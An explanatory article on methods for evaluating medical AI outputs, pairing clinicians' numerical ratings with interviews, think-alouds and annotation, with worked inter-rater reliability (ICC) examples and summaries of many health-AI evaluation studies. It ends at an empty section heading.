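# Interviewing clinicians alongside numerical ratings of AI outputs

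## What the ratings and the interviews are

Researchers who study medical AI often ask clinicians to score what a system writes, and some also interview those clinicians about how they judged it. Most of the systems are large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to a question. The clinicians all score on the same numerical scale. Researchers record and transcribe the interviews, then sort them for recurring points. Using both methods is a form of mixed-methods research, which combines numerical data with people's own accounts.

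Suppose a patient with diabetes and kidney disease asks a chatbot about ketogenic diets, which are very low in carbohydrate. The answer describes the benefits and drawbacks correctly and ends by warning that people with kidney disease should avoid the diet. A physician rates its safety 4 out of 5. When an interviewer asks about the score, she says the warning was the only line this patient needed and should have come first. This example is invented, but physicians made similar complaints in interviews for *Between Knowledge and Care* (2025), a study of AI answers about type 2 diabetes. They said safety failures rarely came from wrong facts. More often, a critical warning was missing, came late, or was worded too softly to convey urgency.

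### Scoring

In a scored evaluation, people give numbers or ranks to AI outputs, usually on a fixed set of dimensions such as accuracy, safety and clarity. The rubric lists those dimensions and describes what each score means. For *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynecology experts scored 90 AI answers to questions that patients ask after a diagnosis of high-risk human papillomavirus. On their rubric, a safety score of 1 means the answer contains clearly dangerous advice, and a 4 means "Generally safe with minor limitations." The imagined physician's 4 roughly fits that wording because she did find a limitation, but it may not have been minor for a patient with kidney disease.

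A rating scale is the set of values a rater may choose from. Health researchers mostly use Likert scales, which have a small number of ordered points. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, ten anesthesiologists scored answers about sedation from 1, "very inappropriate", to 5, "highly appropriate", and the researchers used the mean of the ten scores to measure each answer's quality. Other studies add yes-or-no items. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians scored answers to patients' online posts from 1 to 5 on medical accuracy, potential harm and other dimensions, and also flagged any invented facts. The main alternative to rating is ranking. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared answers in pairs.

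Blinding means hiding from raters who or what wrote each answer, so that a system's reputation cannot influence the score. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared replies to prostate cancer patients, some written by a bot built on GPT-4 and some by the patients' own care team. In the first round, the clinicians could see which was which. They found it hard to compare the replies fairly and recommended that the researchers hide the source from then on.

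A research team could avoid the expense of clinicians by using another language model as the judge. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools* tested this by giving several models the same blinded pairs that the specialists saw. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but differed on the other ranks. One judge, GPT-5.5, had an average correlation with the specialists of −0.200 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Pooling the models into a jury raised the correlation only to −0.067.

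### Interviewing

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a prepared list of topics but may follow up freely. The interviewer might ask every cardiologist in a study whether any of the AI's answers seemed unsafe, then ask one who mentions a drug interaction what the answer should have contained. In a think-aloud, the clinician talks while doing the task. A radiologist rating an AI-drafted report might say, before entering a score, that she cannot find the comparison with the previous scan.

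Either method produces transcripts, which researchers usually study using thematic analysis. They attach short labels, or codes, to passages and group the codes into recurring themes. One physician complains that a chatbot never ruled out ketogenic diets for people with kidney disease, and another that it played down the need to stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, before a scan that uses contrast dye. A coder might label the first passage "missing prohibition" and the second "warning played down", and later put both under a theme of weak safety signals.

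### A paired study from start to finish

*Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a fuller version of the 2025 diabetes paper, shows the whole sequence, starting with what patients ask. Twenty-one people with type 2 diabetes in northern China wrote down 784 questions they had put to AI tools, copying some and paraphrasing others from memory. Physicians and researchers cut these to 66, based on how often a question came up, how much it mattered clinically and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Because they deliberately kept some rare but risky questions, an average over the 66 does not represent what patients ordinarily ask.

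The team then entered each question into four systems (GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and ERNIE Bot 4.5), starting a new session each time so that earlier exchanges could not affect the answer. Seven physicians, five of them specialists in endocrinology or metabolic disorders, independently scored each answer out of 120 points, with up to 30 each for accuracy and safety and up to 20 each for clarity, "integrity" (completeness) and "action orientation" (concrete, practical steps). Each physician therefore had 1,320 scores to give, covering 264 answers on five dimensions, and could also add written comments.

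The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and followed the scoring, though other studies hold them before or during it. Interviewers asked for general impressions, reasoning about each dimension and question type, and concrete examples; one prompt was "Can you recall an example where an AI response felt unsafe?" Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, agreed on a shared codebook, and grouped the codes into themes, some matching the rubric's dimensions and others covering what physicians wanted from future systems. The 2025 version instead calls the analysis "reflexive" thematic analysis, which usually treats the analyst's own interpretation as part of the method and uses no fixed codebook, so it is unclear from the two papers how strictly the coders worked.

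The blinding is similarly uncertain. Chen and colleagues report that they anonymized the answers, but the physicians discuss the four systems by name in the interviews, so they had learned which was which by then. If they already knew while scoring, the systems' reputations may have affected their scores.

The last step is to compare the scores with the transcripts. Answers to questions about how to take medication had the lowest average, 88.44 of 120, against 99.19 for factual questions. The interviews offer an explanation: physicians were content for AI to explain how a drug works, but thought it out of its depth once a patient asked about changing a dose. Sometimes the comparison complicates a good score. ERNIE Bot had the highest average for action orientation, 17.14 of 20, because it gave direct, step-by-step instructions. In the interviews physicians called the same style risky, since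 a patient might follow confident steps whose underlying explanation was unsound. (All four models are old by now, and their ranking is of interest only as an illustration of the method.)

Scores let researchers compare many outputs on one scale. Interviews can't do this, and talking through 264 answers with seven physicians would be impractical. Researchers hope to learn from interviews the reasons behind the scores, and to find criteria that the rubric lacks. Chen and colleagues' rubric had no dimension for empathy, for example, but their physicians brought it up, and one described the replies to a frightened patient as "checkbox lines". Interviews can also bring out conditions of use, which a rubric score can't express. Another physician would accept AI as a drafting assistant, provided that a doctor reviewed anything about medication changes before the patient saw it.

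### How health-AI studies use human raters

Three recent broad reviews show how common numerical ratings and clinician interviews are. The reviews overlap in subject but differ in scope, so their counts cannot be added together.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, August 2026) examined 71 studies that had appeared by July 2025. In 51 of them, the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Five raters or fewer took part in 47 studies, and 22 of those had only one or two. The most common tools were five-point Likert scales, used in 24 studies, and rubrics the researchers wrote themselves, used in 23. Only two studies used a validated instrument, meaning a standard questionnaire that earlier research has tested. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes similarly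 small panels in research on patient information, where groups of two to five clinical experts are nearly universal.

The studies that Yang and colleagues list under each dimension give the following counts. One study can appear in several rows.

| Dimension | What raters judged | Studies, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts, agreement with guidelines, sound sources | 56 |
| Relevance | Fit to the question and situation, usable guidance | 38 |
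| Completeness | Coverage of the essential points | 37 |
| Clarity | Ease of understanding, logical order | 27 |
| Safety | Potential for harm or confusion, provision of warnings | 18 |
| Consistency | Stable answers on repetition, no contradictions | 13 |

About a quarter of the studies rated safety, far fewer than rated the most common criteria. Only one of them had raters score whether the answer gave appropriate warnings, so hardly any rubric in this literature would have separately recorded the fault that the physicians in the diabetes study described.

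An earlier and larger review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), covered 142 studies. Of these, 41 reported that they blinded their raters, 20 reported that they did not, and 80 did not report either way. Based on this material, the review proposes QUEST as a standard framework for planning human evaluations. Its letters stand for five principles: the quality of the information (Q), the model's understanding of the question and its reasoning (U), its style of expression (E), safety and possible harm (S), and the user's trust (T). These principles are divided into 17 dimensions, from accuracy to empathy.

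QUEST has three phases. During planning, the team decides on the purpose, the dimensions to rate and the number of outputs, then chooses and trains the raters. During implementation and adjudication, the raters score the outputs, the team measures how closely they agree, and experts help settle disagreements. The team may then revise the guidelines and repeat the scoring until it reaches consensus. During scoring and review, the team averages the scores for each dimension and compares the results with automatic measures. For clinical decision support, where AI advises clinicians about patients, Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs and six raters. The studies of that kind in their review had a median of 22 outputs and two raters.

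QUEST has raters discuss their scores to reach agreement, but none of its three phases includes an interview about how each person judged, and even trust is one of the dimensions they score.

The reviews contain much less about interviews. Yang and colleagues sort methods into Likert scales, rubrics, validated instruments, checklists and combinations of these, with no category for interviews, so their review would not show which studies included them. The best indication comes from Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 96 studies of AI in health communication, published between 2023 and 2025, in *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care*. Of these studies, 93 evaluated the AI in practice, and accuracy was the most frequent measure, used in 48. Chang and colleagues mention interviews with experts and patients among the methods but do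 not count them. They classify three of the 96 studies as mixed-methods and one as qualitative. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) similarly observes that most human evaluations focus on the model's performance and often overlook how physicians interpret and trust its output. Studies that pair interviews with ratings are evidently uncommon, but nobody has established their exact share.

### Methods that resemble the interview

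Researchers apply the label "mixed methods" to several designs, so a study with that label may not include interviews. In *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation*, experts judged a chatbot's conversations on a rubric of yes-or-no items, and their written feedback was the qualitative part. *Development of a generative AI agent for family support* likewise relies on experts' free-text comments on 477 AI responses about caring for a child with anorexia nervosa. Such comments have an advantage, since the expert writes each one about a particular output with that output in view. But when a rater writes "too vague", there is no interviewer to ask which part was vague or what harm might follow.

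Usability questionnaires measure how easy and convenient a tool is to use. A clinician can find a chatbot very easy to use and still think its advice on insulin is poor.

Attitude surveys are even further away, because respondents need not look at any AI output. *AI for mental health* interviewed eight clinicians about possible uses of AI in psychiatry and built a questionnaire from their answers. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, by a team at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, combined a survey with semi-structured interviews, but both covered clinicians' perceptions of decision-support systems and neither collected scores of particular outputs. Such studies record what clinicians expect of AI in general, so they cannot explain why someone gave a particular answer a certain score.

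Interviewers can also ask clinicians about specific AI output without collecting scores. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewers showed cardiovascular professionals a patient case with three kinds of AI-generated explanation, varying the order between interviews. The clinicians were responding to specific output, as raters do, but a paired study would also have needed scores from the same people to compare with what they said.

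## What a numerical rating leaves out

When several clinicians score the same answers, researchers can measure inter-rater reliability, meaning how closely the scores agree. Comparing the scores can show, for example, that one rater is stricter than the others, but not why. This is a major reason to interview raters as well.

### Measuring agreement

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is a common measure of agreement between raters. It is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the rated answers, and it normally lies between 0 and 1. Studies in which several clinicians rate the same material often use the version called ICC(2,1). The 2 refers to a statistical model that treats both the answers and the raters as random samples from larger groups. The 1 means that the result applies to one rater's scores, not to an average over raters.

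In this model, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation*, each score is a sum of four parts: the overall average, the amount by which this answer is better or worse than average, the rater's bias (a general tendency to score high or low), and noise. ICC(2,1) compares how much the last three parts vary:

ICC(2,1) = answer variance / (answer variance + rater variance + noise variance)

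Nobody can observe these variances directly, so researchers estimate them from a table of scores. With n answers and k raters, the formula becomes:

ICC(2,1) = (MSA − MSE) / [MSA + (k − 1) × MSE + (k / n) × (MSR − MSE)]

- MSA, the mean square for answers, measures how far apart the answers' average scores are. Take each answer's average over the raters, square its distance from the overall average, add up the squares, multiply by k and divide by n − 1.
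- MSR, the mean square for raters, measures differences in strictness. Take each rater's average over the answers, square its distance from the overall average, add up the squares, multiply by n and divide by k − 1.
- MSE, the mean square for error, measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for strictness. From each score, subtract the answer's average and the rater's average, then add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by (n − 1) × (k − 1).

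Subtracting MSE in the numerator removes the differences between answers that noise alone would produce. The last term in the denominator lowers the ICC when some raters are stricter than others.

Suppose three clinicians score the same four answers from 1 to 5.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
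| Rater C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Raters A and B put the answers in the same order, but B always scores two points lower. Their average scores for the four answers are 2, 3, 4 and 3, so MSA is 2 × (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 1.33. MSR is 4 × (1 + 1) / 1, or 8. MSE is 0, because B's strictness accounts for all the disagreement. ICC(2,1) is therefore 1.33 / (1.33 + 0.5 × 8), or 0.25.

Raters A and C have the same average, so neither is stricter and MSR is 0. But they disagree about which answers are better. Their average scores for the four answers are 3.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 3.5, which makes MSA 0.67. MSE is also 0.67, so the numerator of ICC(2,1), MSA − MSE, is 0, and ICC(2,1) is 0 too.

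A and C never differ by more than one point, whereas A and B differ by two points on every answer, yet A and C have the lower ICC. The reason is that the ICC depends on how well raters tell the answers apart as well as on how close their scores are. The differences between A and C's joint averages are no larger than noise would produce, so their scores contain no evidence that any answer is better than another. (Four answers are far too few for a real estimate. The cases only show the arithmetic.)

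A second version of the ICC, the consistency ICC, separates the two kinds of disagreement. It leaves rater variance out of the denominator, so a constant difference in strictness does not lower it. It is 1 for A and B, and still 0 for A and C. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when raters are biased. If the consistency ICC is clearly larger than ICC(2,1), at least one rater is systematically stricter or more lenient than the others.

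*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) used language models to judge AI answers about mental health. For empathy and helpfulness, the consistency ICC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, while the absolute-agreement ICC, or ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.29 to 0.74. The judges largely agreed on which systems did better but used the scale differently.

### Why one rater is stricter than another

Rater B's two missing points could have several explanations. She may think every answer should have told the patient when to seek urgent care. She may save a 4 or 5 for answers she would send without editing, or she may have misread the rubric. The scores, and any statistics calculated from them, would be the same in each case.

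Medical examiners have known a similar problem for more than a century, and call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006) measured the effect in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, using a British clinical examination in which two examiners watch the same encounter and mark it independently, so any consistent gap between their marks must come from the examiners. Across 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners, differences in strictness accounted for about 12% of the variance attributed to candidates, examiners and test stations, and differences between candidates for about 87%. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a much larger effect in a test of communication skills, where examiners' strictness accounted for 44% of the variability in scores and students' ability for only 10.3%.

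McManus and colleagues had enough data to estimate each examiner's strictness, and calculated that adjusting for it would have moved about 4% of candidates between pass and fail. They also found that more experienced examiners tended to be stricter, but concluded that the reasons for the differences "are not clear". They mention a suggestion that strict examiners think mainly of future patients and lenient ones mainly of the candidates. Marks alone could not show whether that is true, but the examiners might have been able to say.

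### More raters make a more reliable average

A common remedy for disagreement is to average the scores of several raters. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For raters A and B, whose ICC is 0.25, the average of their scores has a reliability of 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.40. The formula assumes that additional raters would be similar to the existing ones and make independent errors. The British examination benefits from the same effect because ten examiners assess each candidate. According to *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, a follow-up study, this dilutes the influence of any one hawk or dove.

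Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) report both single-rater and averaged figures in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*. They built 12 cases from the readings of continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. Six senior diabetes specialists in Britain each wrote answers to patients' questions about two of the cases, and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. The specialists then scored the chatbot's answers and one another's without being told who wrote them. Three specialists rated each of the 288 answers on six dimensions, which gave 864 ratings.

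| Dimension | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 | 0.254 |
| Clarity | 0.214 | 0.449 |
| Personalization | 0.219 | 0.457 |
| Actionability | 0.324 | 0.590 |
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 |

The specialists agreed least about clinical accuracy, the dimension where one might most expect a right answer. Averaging their ratings improved reliability on every dimension, by almost exactly as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Researchers often regard an ICC above 0.8 as good, but by the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take 42 such specialists for accuracy and nine for empathy.

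For overall quality, the single-rater ICC was 0.272 across all the answers, but only 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the specialists'. Within each group, the raters agreed little about which answers were best. Much of their agreement was probably that the chatbot's answers were better as a group, averaging 4.37 out of 5 against 3.58 for the specialists' answers.

Even a highly reliable average may not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from rater to rater, but it preserves any error that the raters share. In Guo and colleagues' study, when the specialists guessed who had written an answer, they were right 87.5% of the time. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, and the others averaged 73. Guo and colleagues found no evidence that length explained the difference in overall quality, but they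 could not rule out that the chatbot's recognizable style had influenced the scores. If all the raters were attracted to that style, recruiting more raters like them would measure its appeal more precisely without bringing the average any closer to the quality of the advice.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' ratings of answers to clinical questions with a check of the literature those answers cited. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital submitted real dilemmas about treating patients, 25 in each of two stages. In the first stage, they questioned three AI tools themselves. In the second, they received four answers to each dilemma, three from the AI tools and one from a human researcher, without knowing which was which. They rated their satisfaction with each answer on eight items, including reliability and relevance. A researcher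 who could not see these ratings checked whether the cited sources existed and were relevant to the case.

Physicians' satisfaction with the AI answers correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the citations. About 65% of the sources cited by one model, GPT-o1, did not exist, and this had no apparent effect on satisfaction. OpenEvidence, a tool designed for healthcare, invented no sources, but the physicians were no more satisfied with its answers. In the blinded stage, they did rate the human researcher's answers somewhat higher for reliability, clarity and new information, although the overall median was 4 out of 5 for both human and AI answers.

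The study did not measure whether the advice was accurate or safe, so an answer with invented references could still have been medically sound. It is also unclear why the references made so little difference. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, or the pressure to reach an answer with limited information. The physicians may also have relied on their own knowledge and never opened the references. Satisfaction scores don't show which explanation is right. An interviewer could at least have asked each physician whether they had looked anything up.

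### The argument for interviewing raters

The argument for pairing interviews with scores has four premises: clinicians can give the same score for different reasons, those reasons matter when a hospital decides how to use a system, clinicians can report at least some of those reasons, and cheaper records would not include them. If any of these premises is false, interviews are probably not worth the expense.

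Some direct evidence shows that the same score can have different reasons. Guo and colleagues asked the specialists to flag any answer that raised a minor or major safety concern. The totals were almost equal, with 43 flags for the chatbot's answers and 45 for the specialists'. Raters could also explain a flag in writing, and 20 of the 23 explanations they wrote were about the chatbot's answers. Most of these 20 were about whether a patient would qualify for a GLP-1 drug, a type of diabetes and weight-loss medicine, under the body mass index rules of Britain's National Health Service. Guo and colleagues warn that similar numbers of flags may conceal different concerns. The evidence is weak, however, because the specialists usually recognized the chatbot's answers and may simply have been more inclined to explain what was wrong with them.

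These comments also suggest why the reasons behind a rating matter for deployment. Eligibility for a GLP-1 drug depends on local policy, so a developer might fix the problem by adding the British rules to the chatbot's reference material, and a hospital in another country might not have the problem at all. Three other comments concerned how to take acarbose, another diabetes drug, and bad advice about a dose could harm a patient anywhere. A rater could give the same number for either concern on the study's scale.

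*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021) reports on 11 months that Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent in the radiology department of a large American hospital, where senior radiologists were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The tools analyzed medical images. One estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray, for example, and another looked for cancer in mammograms. Their developers reported high accuracy, for most of the tools as an AUC, a number that summarizes how well a tool's outputs match a set of correct labels, with 1 as a perfect match. The bone-age tool had an AUC of 0.989 and the mammogram tool 0.93.

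The hospital then tried the tools on its own patients' images, and none met expectations. One radiologist complained that the brain-tumor tool's outlines included half the scalp. To find out why the tools fell short, the radiologists examined how the developers had produced their figures. To make the comparison with the AI fair, the experts labeling the mammograms had seen only the current image. In practice radiologists always check earlier images, and one said the procedure was "not even close to real practice." The breast ultrasound tool used two cropped images and ignored clinical information that the radiologists considered essential. For bone age and brain tumors, experts followed several different standards, so a tool could match one group's labels and still look wrong to another.

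The radiologists also had reasons for accepting some errors. They were willing to go ahead with a tool that moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue, even if it raised false alarms, because a radiologist would still read every image. They remained undecided about the two breast cancer tools, whose errors could affect a diagnosis. An accuracy figure doesn't show how the hospital will use the output, so it could not have settled whether to go ahead with any of these tools.

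Lebovitz and colleagues' findings partly support the premise that clinicians can report useful reasons. The radiologists also accepted the accuracy figures at first. They identified the problems after disappointing trials, by reading documentation and arguing with colleagues over several months. A single interview at the start might have revealed none of these problems. Most of what they found also concerned how the developers had built and tested the tools, which other people could check. Explaining one's own judgment is harder, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt how well people do it. Still, raters' explanations can make sense of scores that would otherwise look like noise. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, found ICCs of only 0.087 to 0.295 among three psychiatrists, and used interviews to trace the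 disagreement to different clinical frameworks.

### Could cheaper records do the same job?

The easiest premise to challenge is that records that take less work than interviews would miss raters' reasons, since researchers could ask raters to write them down, most obviously in a comment box beside each score. The main weakness of this approach is that busy clinicians often leave an optional box empty. In Guo and colleagues' study, 65 of the 88 safety flags had no explanation. The 23 comments may not be typical of the reasons behind the other flags, because raters chose which flags to explain.

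Researchers could make comments compulsory, or ask raters to mark exactly where an answer goes wrong. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did both in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They built a platform called CREOLA to check notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. They recruited 50 doctors and had two check each note sentence by sentence against the transcript. The doctors labeled a sentence in the note a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and labeled a sentence in the transcript an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise minor. The doctors had to explain each label in their own words,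 and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found that 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the 450 notes (1.47%) were hallucinations, and that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They classified 44% of the hallucinations as major, but only 16.7% of the omissions. A rating of each note's overall accuracy from 1 to 5 would not have shown that omissions were more common but hallucinations were more often major. The doctors also recorded where each hallucination occurred, and major ones were most common in the plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

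This gave the developers enough information to revise their instructions to the model. They checked the new notes in the same way, and in one series of experiments reduced major omissions from 61 to 0. The method was also fairly cheap. The doctors received £5 per note, so two doctors for each of 450 notes would cost about £4,500, not counting the senior clinician's time. Interviews would probably have added little if the aim was to find factual errors in a summary.

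Line-by-line annotation works less well for other tasks. The CREOLA doctors had a transcript that showed what each note should contain. Raters judging a chatbot's reply to a patient have no such reference text, so they must decide for themselves what the reply should have included. Some faults also don't belong to any one sentence. In the invented ketogenic-diet example, the answer's only fault was that the crucial warning came last, so an annotator using CREOLA's categories would have nothing to label.

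Written explanations also do not allow follow-up questions. Two doctors might disagree about whether an omission is major because one assumes that a colleague will read the note before the patient's next visit. Under CREOLA's procedure, the senior clinician chooses a single label, and the final data do not show that the doctors had different uses in mind. An interviewer could ask each doctor who they expected to read the note and whether a different reader would change their judgment.

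Interviews do not have to continue indefinitely to be useful in this way. Once clinicians have pointed out that a warning can come too late, researchers can add "late warning" to the rubric or annotation categories, and later raters can record the problem without an interview.

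## Interviewing before, during and after scoring

Researchers can interview clinicians before, during or after scoring, or between rounds. Clinicians interviewed beforehand can suggest dimensions for the rubric. Interviewed afterwards, they can explain their scores, but by then they may have forgotten what they were thinking.

### Before scoring

A team that needs a rubric can ask clinicians what to include. At Delft University of Technology, Degachi, Dhar and colleagues did this for chatbots that advise families on healthy living (*Towards a Domain Expert Evaluation Framework for Conversational Search in Healthcare*, 2025). They interviewed eleven professionals in the Netherlands, including three general practitioners, three psychologists and a pediatrician, for 45 to 60 minutes each.

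The professionals first answered general questions, such as what criteria they would use to judge a chatbot's health advice. They then tried a prototype built on GPT-3.5 and Dutch public health websites, and finally criticized and added to a draft list of criteria. The team derived seven dimensions from the transcripts. Three concern the chatbot's knowledge (accuracy, relevance and completeness), and four concern how it interacts with people (context-seeking, empathy, trustworthiness and fluency).

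Context-seeking means asking for information the user has left out. Reacting to one reply, a participant said the prototype should have asked the child's age. None of the common dimensions in Yang and colleagues' review of 71 studies deals specifically with this fault, so the interviews found something a standard rubric could miss.

The seven dimensions do not represent eleven independent opinions, however, because later participants were responding partly to earlier ones. Degachi and colleagues based the draft list on earlier papers, a workshop and the interviews they had already done. Clinicians may also overlook a problem. One participant hoped the chatbot would not be biased, since bias seemed "more a human thing". Nobody in the study scored answers on the seven dimensions, so it is unknown whether clinicians could apply them consistently.

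Clinicians' interview comments usually need rewriting before raters can use them. The seven specialists who wrote scoring criteria for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) followed rules that would help. Each criterion described one expected or prohibited behavior, and each medical claim had a traceable source. For example, the comment "It should know the family better" might become the criterion "asks the child's age before recommending a bedtime."

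### During scoring

A think-aloud can capture details a clinician would probably not remember an hour later, such as hesitating between a 3 and a 4 or skimming the last paragraph. But talking takes attention, and a rater who has to comment on every answer may look for faults she would otherwise have passed over, so her scores might differ from those she would have given in silence. Researchers can check for this by having each clinician score a random selection of answers silently. A think-aloud also misses judgments that come too quickly to put into words.

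In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024), researchers noted what nine people with coding experience said as they used a tool called EvalGen to give a language model's outputs a thumbs up or down. The model's task was usually to extract names from tweets. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Anyone who saw only the grades would have counted both outputs as failures.

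The participants also changed their standards as they went along, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

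If clinicians' criteria drift too, a 3 from the start of a session may not mean the same as a 3 from the end. Scoring practice answers that don't count toward the results would let much of the drift happen before the real scoring begins. Researchers can also give each clinician the answers in a different random order, so that drift doesn't favor one system. They can also have clinicians score the first few answers again at the end.

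Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for drift in the criteria of experts, including five dietitians. In 90-minute interviews, each dietitian wrote criteria for three nutrition tasks, first from the task alone and then after reading three AI answers. Before seeing any answers, none wrote a criterion about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 such criteria each. One added a ban on paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them for weight loss.

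By contrast, new criteria about follow-up questions to the patient fell from an average of 2.6 per dietitian to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may narrow people's attention to what those answers contain. The dietitians may also have had little to add, because they had already written those criteria. But after seeing the answers, experts, lay people and language models all tended to write criteria about features the answers already had, such as bulleted lists. A rubric based only on reactions to current systems could therefore leave out things that none of those systems do. It seems best to ask clinicians for criteria both before and after they see any output, and to record when they gave each one.

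### After scoring

Interviewing after scoring is the obvious way to explain results, because the interviewer already has the scores and can ask about the puzzling ones. Chen and colleagues did this in their diabetes study. The main danger is that clinicians will reconstruct their reasons instead of remembering them. A clinician who has forgotten why she gave a 2 may reread the answer, find a fault, and sincerely report it as her reason. Holding the interview soon after scoring and providing a copy of the answer help with forgetting, but can't rule out reconstruction.

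Clinicians can also report afterwards where the scoring method failed. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) studied Hyperscribe, which listens to consultations and drafts entries for the patient's record. Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the work. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, with two working independently on each case. They compared three to five AI-written notes, chose the best and worst, and wrote weighted criteria for what a good note on that patient should contain. A language model then scored notes against these criteria.

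When they had finished, the clinicians answered a 45-question survey. They named three things that were hard to turn into criteria:

- Treatment plans, such as changes to medication and follow-up visits. One clinician said the rubrics "tended to be very generic" and suited some situations poorly, mostly because of treatment plans.
- Who a statement was about. Hyperscribe sometimes recorded a clinician's personal anecdote as part of the patient's history.
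- The patient's emotions.

Some also found it artificial to separate the best note from the worst when the two hardly differed. An interviewer could have asked the clinician who complained about treatment plans to pick a plan she thought was good and explain what was missing from her criteria.

Mistakes about who said what were easier to report from a real consultation. One Hyperscribe user commented that a note had attributed the psychiatric problems of a patient's father to the patient. The developers rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a transcription service that recognized speakers better. They received only two more such comments.

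### Between rounds

Interviews between rounds let researchers revise the system or the rubric before scoring again. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to suggest questions that patients could ask their doctors about laboratory results. In the first round, three family physicians each rated the questions for one patient, 126 in all. They judged whether each question was clearly phrased and clinically valid, and scored it from 1 to 5 on clinical appropriateness, significance for the patient's health and their own willingness to answer it.

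In interviews after this round, the physicians said the most important questions were about abnormal results and the patient's current conditions. They also identified some invented connections, such as a question linking insulin use to thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The team revised its instructions to focus on abnormal results, link them to the patient's diagnoses and medicines, use simpler language and produce no more than 20 questions per patient.

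For the same three patients, average appropriateness then rose from 3.98 to 4.41, significance from 4.08 to 4.32 and willingness to answer from 4.29 to 4.40. For the third round, the team added examples of good and bad questions to the instructions, but no physician's scores changed significantly.

The improvement in the second round is encouraging, but the interviews may not have caused it. The team also had the physicians' ratings, and did not test a version revised from the ratings alone. The limit of 20 questions could have raised the average by itself, if it removed the weaker questions. He and colleagues did keep the rating questions the same while they changed the system. If they had changed both, the scores from the two rounds would not have been comparable. A team that revises its rubric should therefore rescore some of the old outputs with the new version.

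Two papers suggest ways to control such revisions. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a language model compares experts' comments with an existing rubric. It keeps or strengthens each criterion and adds new ones only where the comments expose a gap. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tests a rubric by using it to predict what experts will comment on. When a prediction fails, the model determines whether a concern is missing from the rubric or a criterion is too broad or unclear about when it applies. Researchers could test an interview-based rubric the same way, by checking whether it predicts the complaints of clinicians they have not yet interviewed.

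### Choosing which answers to discuss

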